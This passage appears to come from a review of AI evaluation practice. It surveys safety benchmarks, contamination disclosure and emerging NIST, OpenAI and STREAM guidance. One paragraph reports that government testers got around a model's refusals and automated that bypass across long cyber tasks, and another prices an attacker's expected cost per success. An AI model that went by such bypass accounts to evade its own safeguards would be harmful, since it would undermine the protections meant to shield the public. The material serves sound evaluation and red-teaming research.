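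A written test is fast enough to run on every new model, and evaluators can use it to compare models on the knowledge a threat requires. A high score is a good reason to run a trial or add safeguards while waiting for one, but it does not establish that novices could carry out the work. A low score can be falsely reassuring, even on questions that any useful assistant would have to answer, because a person using the model may do better than the model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Some participants had found questions from the exam online, which may explain part of the difference, but people can also combine several models' answers and check them against other sources.

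## Surveys of published evaluations, and the standards now being written

Written tests will stay in use, so it matters how well people build and report all of them, not only the few famous ones that auditors have examined closely. Three groups of researchers have surveyed published tests or reports of test results, and several organisations are now writing guidance to improve them.

### What published safety tests measure

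Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They coded each by hand for which risks it covers, how it measures them, and how it connects its score to real-world harm.

Most of the 210 (170, or 81%) test only for known risks with inputs fixed in advance, such as a list of prompts that have tricked models before. Another 33 search for new examples of a known kind of failure. Five draw on problems that machine learning researchers have documented but safety testers rarely consider, and two look for behaviour that nobody had predicted.

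In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only measure is the share of attempts that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. In 143 (68%), the model replies only once. Yu and colleagues want every benchmark to state which risks it covers and which it leaves out, and they found that 72 (34%) do so explicitly. They describe all these counts as indicative trends, not precise measurements.

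Some of these features are faults only in certain tests. An evaluator who follows a threat model deliberately tests a known risk, and the threshold in the insider example, success in 10% of attempts, is itself a pass rate. The 81% figure is more worrying for the field as a whole, because a developer could run dozens of these benchmarks and still miss a danger that nobody had listed.

To connect scores with real use, Yu and colleagues also propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are. The table shows this calculation for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with request rates from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The last column is the product of the two before it.

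| Kind of request | Share answered | Share of all requests | Answered, per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The paper gives about 1,150 and 120 for the last two rows, which don't follow from its inputs. Its main point still holds after the correction, since refusal rates that all look high correspond to very different numbers of harmful answers. The method suits common harms better than rare ones. Requests for help with a biological weapon may be a tiny share of all requests, but one useful answer could do more harm than thousands of insults.

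The researchers' trial benchmark, on mental health advice for American teenagers, shows another limit. They estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm in conversations about suicide attempts was about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's. Both models gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the researchers assumed that ChatGPT had about twenty times Claude's share of users. The estimate is useful to a health agency deciding where to act first, but it is weak evidence about which model is safer.

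Tests of general ability also have problems. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or tendency it is named for. They found recurring weaknesses in what the benchmarks set out to measure, in their tasks and in their scoring, and made eight recommendations. The benchmarks came from peer-reviewed papers, so ordinary peer review evidently doesn't remove these weaknesses.

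### What reports disclose

Angulo and colleagues, who proposed the five types of contamination, examined how people report scores. They collected 41 documents, 21 from seven organisations and 20 evaluation papers, and included 38 in the final figures. Two coders who had not helped design the study worked independently. They took the first capability score in each document's main text and recorded whether the document fully stated, partly stated or omitted each of eight facts about it. The researchers had registered the rules in advance.

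| Fact about the score | Fully stated | At least partly stated | Agreement between coders (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for subgroups of items | 39% | 58% | 0.18 |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% | 0.10 |
| How to generate new items | 11% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% | 0.33 |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% | 0.00 |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% | 0.31 |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% | 0.00 |
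| Acquired contamination | 5% | 38% | 0.24 |

No document addressed all five types of contamination. The figure for acquired contamination comes from the 21 documents in which the model could find answers during the test, and only one of those fully stated what the evaluators had done about it.

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which compares the coders' agreement with what chance would produce:

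κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The median over the eight facts is low, at 0.21. When one of the coders judged documents a second time, the two sets of judgements agreed at 0.84, but this check covered only five documents.

Kappa can also be low because a fact is rare. If one coder marks derivative contamination as absent from all 29 documents used to measure agreement, and the other marks it as absent from 23, they agree on 79% of the documents, but chance agreement is also 79%, so κ is zero. This is probably why two rows show no agreement beyond chance despite 79% raw agreement on both.

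For elicitation budgets, the coders gave the same code to only 48% of documents, which rarity doesn't explain. They disagreed about how precisely a document had to identify its harness, and an author who hadn't coded any documents settled the disputed cases. The often-quoted 13% therefore depends heavily on how much precision is required. Most of the other 87% still say something about elicitation, as do 92% of documents overall.

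Angulo and colleagues have an interest in finding gaps, because they propose a disclosure form to fill them. But some of their results went against their predictions. System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, were the easiest to code and disclosed the least. Benchmark papers disclosed the most on seven of the eight facts. The team thinks system cards have too little room for such detail because each covers dozens of evaluations.

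### Good documents about bad tests

Surveys like these can show which kinds of test are common and what their builders report, but not whether a test works. A reviewer scoring SWE-bench Verified for such a survey would have given it high marks for quality control, because OpenAI documented its expert review carefully, yet the later audit found many faulty problems.

Conversely, a developer may keep a test private and check every transcript without mentioning either in its system card. A survey also gives a benchmark that nobody uses the same weight as one used to decide whether to release a model, and it misses unpublished tests, including those too dangerous to publish.

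Researchers could check whether documentation predicts quality by scoring the documentation in the papers behind tests that others have since audited, such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. If the better-documented tests had fewer errors in their answer keys, a reader could reasonably put more trust in a well-documented test that nobody had audited.

### Where the guidance agrees

The American guidance, NIST AI 800-2, is apparently still a draft. NIST released it for voluntary use in January 2026, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cites that version in the guide it published in July. The two documents agree on a great deal, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because the network based its guide partly on NIST's draft. NIST (2026) also reports that the preliminary consensus among the network's members reflected much of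 NIST's own work.

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 is written for outside evaluators of the most capable models. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is for developers who publish results of chemical and biological tests. Twenty-three experts from government, industry, universities and civil society advised on it. The table compares the recommendations in these three documents.

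| | Network's guide | OpenAI's playbook | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Avoid tests that are too easy or too hard to separate models | If scores still rise with the budget, call the result a lower bound | State which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Contamination | Keep questions or answers private | Prefer private or new tasks, and check whether models reproduce details of them | No item in the checklist |
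| Expertise | Write rubrics with experts, and compare automatic graders with people | Match tests of safeguards to the skill of the expected attacker | Describe the graders and how far they agreed |
| Revision | Begin with small runs, read transcripts, and number each version | Treat broken tasks as a standard risk | Describe quality control, and give results under other test conditions |

According to the network, Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the score reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test, such as a leaked answer key. External validity means that the result also holds outside the test, and reproducibility means that someone else could obtain the same result.

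Reproducibility conflicts with the advice to keep tests private, because outsiders cannot rerun a test they cannot see. As a compromise, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

The network's advice on elicitation also has a drawback, because it leaves fewer items for the final score. It recommends using a handful of items for exploration, 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score, a split that serves the same purpose as METR's separate development tasks. But a test of 100 tasks leaves about 25 for the final score, which doubles the standard error from 5 to 10 percentage points for a model that succeeds half the time. If a model failed all 25, its true success rate could still be as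 high as 11%, so the evaluator could not rule out that it reaches the 10% threshold. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of items matters more.

### A fixed harness or the strongest one

The guidance differs most in how far evaluators should adapt the test to each model. NIST's draft includes comparability among its design principles. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language summary of the draft, gives a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens per agent as an example of keeping a comparison fair. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones took models at least 30 million tokens to finish, so a comparison under such a limit could be fair and still show every model failing.

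OpenAI's answer depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. To claim that one model is better than another, evaluators should use the same tasks, scoring, budget and harness (or small set of harnesses) for both. To claim that a model can or cannot do something, they should use the strongest harness and budget that a capable user could reasonably have. On this view, GPT-6 Astra's lower ARC-AGI-3 score is the one to compare with other models' scores, and its near-perfect score is better evidence of what it can do.

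The network takes a similar position. Evaluators should always score outputs in the same way, but they may change the prompts and settings that produce those outputs to find a model's best performance. A release decision usually depends on that best performance, so a safety evaluator will more often need the strongest harness.

OpenAI applies the same reasoning to safeguards. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a way around the model's refusals, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied it throughout long cyber tasks. Single-prompt tests would not have shown how well the attack worked over many steps. But an evaluator who assumes an unlimited budget may exaggerate the danger, so OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs $200 and 5% succeed, an attacker pays $4,000 on average for one success, which is cheap for a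 criminal group even though the success rate looks low.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least one baseline of its models in Codex. This promotes OpenAI's own product, but a stronger harness also makes its models look more dangerous on a dangerous-capability test. The playbook leaves open how to test propensities. A different harness may change how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do.

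### Building a test is left to others

The network states that its guide does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests or interpret the results. It also leaves out tests of agents, tests that require specialist knowledge, propensity tests and trials with people. The guide mostly covers how to select and run existing question sets. That is a sensible start for new testing firms, but it excludes most of the evaluations that decisions about dangerous models now depend on.

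The omission matters for all four design principles. An evaluator who chooses among existing tests can reject one that is saturated or contaminated, but cannot make its items harder or have a virologist rewrite them. For advice on making such changes, builders must still rely on practitioners' accounts, such as Anthropic's 2024 list.

Some government bodies are learning by building tests themselves. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI released in October 2026 with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). Experts selected the questions, reviewers with doctorates checked them, and the data is withheld from developers. The questions have both harmless and harmful uses. About 30 leading models answered correctly roughly half the time,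 and the best scored 67%. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a harmful use.

DualChem thus follows the advice on expertise and secrecy, and leaves room for models to score higher. However, Scale's research lead says one aim was to study how much help a novice could get, and the reported accuracy measures the models' answers without any novice. The laboratory trial described earlier is a reason not to treat accuracy as a measure of that help.

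### Objections sent to NIST

Eighteen American civil rights and civil society groups wrote to NIST about its draft. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance describes using the draft to test whether language models steer homebuyers to different areas by race. It concluded that the most important decision was what to measure, and that an evaluator could carry out every later step well and still miss discrimination. The groups want NIST to name discrimination as a harm that evaluators must test for in fields such as housing and employment, and to involve lawyers and other non-technical staff in setting the objectives.

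Their trial also revealed two practical problems. People who read the raw data found made-up content and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. And the evaluation used a commercial model as its grader, so it would stop working if the provider withdrew that model. NFHA therefore recommends that evaluators have a procedure ready for replacing the grader. Because a new grader could shift the scores, they would also have to regrade some old answers to keep results comparable.

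The researchers at Princeton University object that the draft treats repeated runs as a matter of cost. They want NIST to make repetition a basic requirement, and to have evaluators reword the instructions and introduce faults such as failed connections. In their study of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped with real technical failures but struggled when somebody phrased the same request differently.

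They also found that wrong answer keys especially distort measurements of whether a model knows when it is right. Suppose a model is 95% confident and correct 95% of the time. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, only about 86% of its answers will be marked correct, and the model will look overconfident. When the researchers kept only verified tasks from τ-bench, nearly every agent scored better on this measure.

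These requests would make evaluations more expensive, since running each task five times under each of three wordings takes fifteen times as many attempts. Earlier calculations showed that an evaluator often learns more from new tasks than from repeating old ones, but repetition is worth the money when a rare failure could be catastrophic or an attacker can retry.

### Fixed standards in a fast-moving field

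A standard can be out of date by the time people adopt it. If a regulator had required SWE-bench Pro on OpenAI's short-lived recommendation, the rule would have mandated a broken test within months. In *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), which addressed an earlier NIST draft about testing in general, Hugging Face praised NIST for avoiding prescriptive methods in a rapidly changing field.

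One reply is to standardise what evaluators report and leave the methods open. A rule that every report must state its token budget will still make sense when budgets are a hundred times larger. McCaslin and colleagues take this approach in STREAM, which they call "version 1" because they expect to revise it. Whatever the test, their checklist also asks developers to state what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed.

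Another approach is to standardise how organisations design assessments. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment until 6 October, sets out four stages through which an organisation develops tests for its own purposes. This approach should remain useful over time, but two developers could both follow it and produce results that can't be compared, and either could choose the tests on which its model looks safest.

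McCaslin and colleagues argue for firmer norms by citing industries that misled the public about safety, with Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests as one example. The Volkswagen case supports outside scrutiny more than it supports fixed tests, since regulators already required the test that the company manipulated.

Somebody also has to decide whether a report meets general requirements, and the coding study by Angulo and colleagues suggests that this is hard. When the researchers sent both coders the same clarification, both changed their judgements but came no closer to agreeing. Ten of their 18 remaining disagreements about acquired contamination were over whether the question applied to the document. If two regulators disagreed as much about the EU's requirement of external validity, a developer could pass with one and fail with the other. Angulo and colleagues have since written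 more exact rules for their form, such as treating acquired contamination as not applicable when a model has no source of information beyond its weights, but nobody has yet tested whether those rules help.
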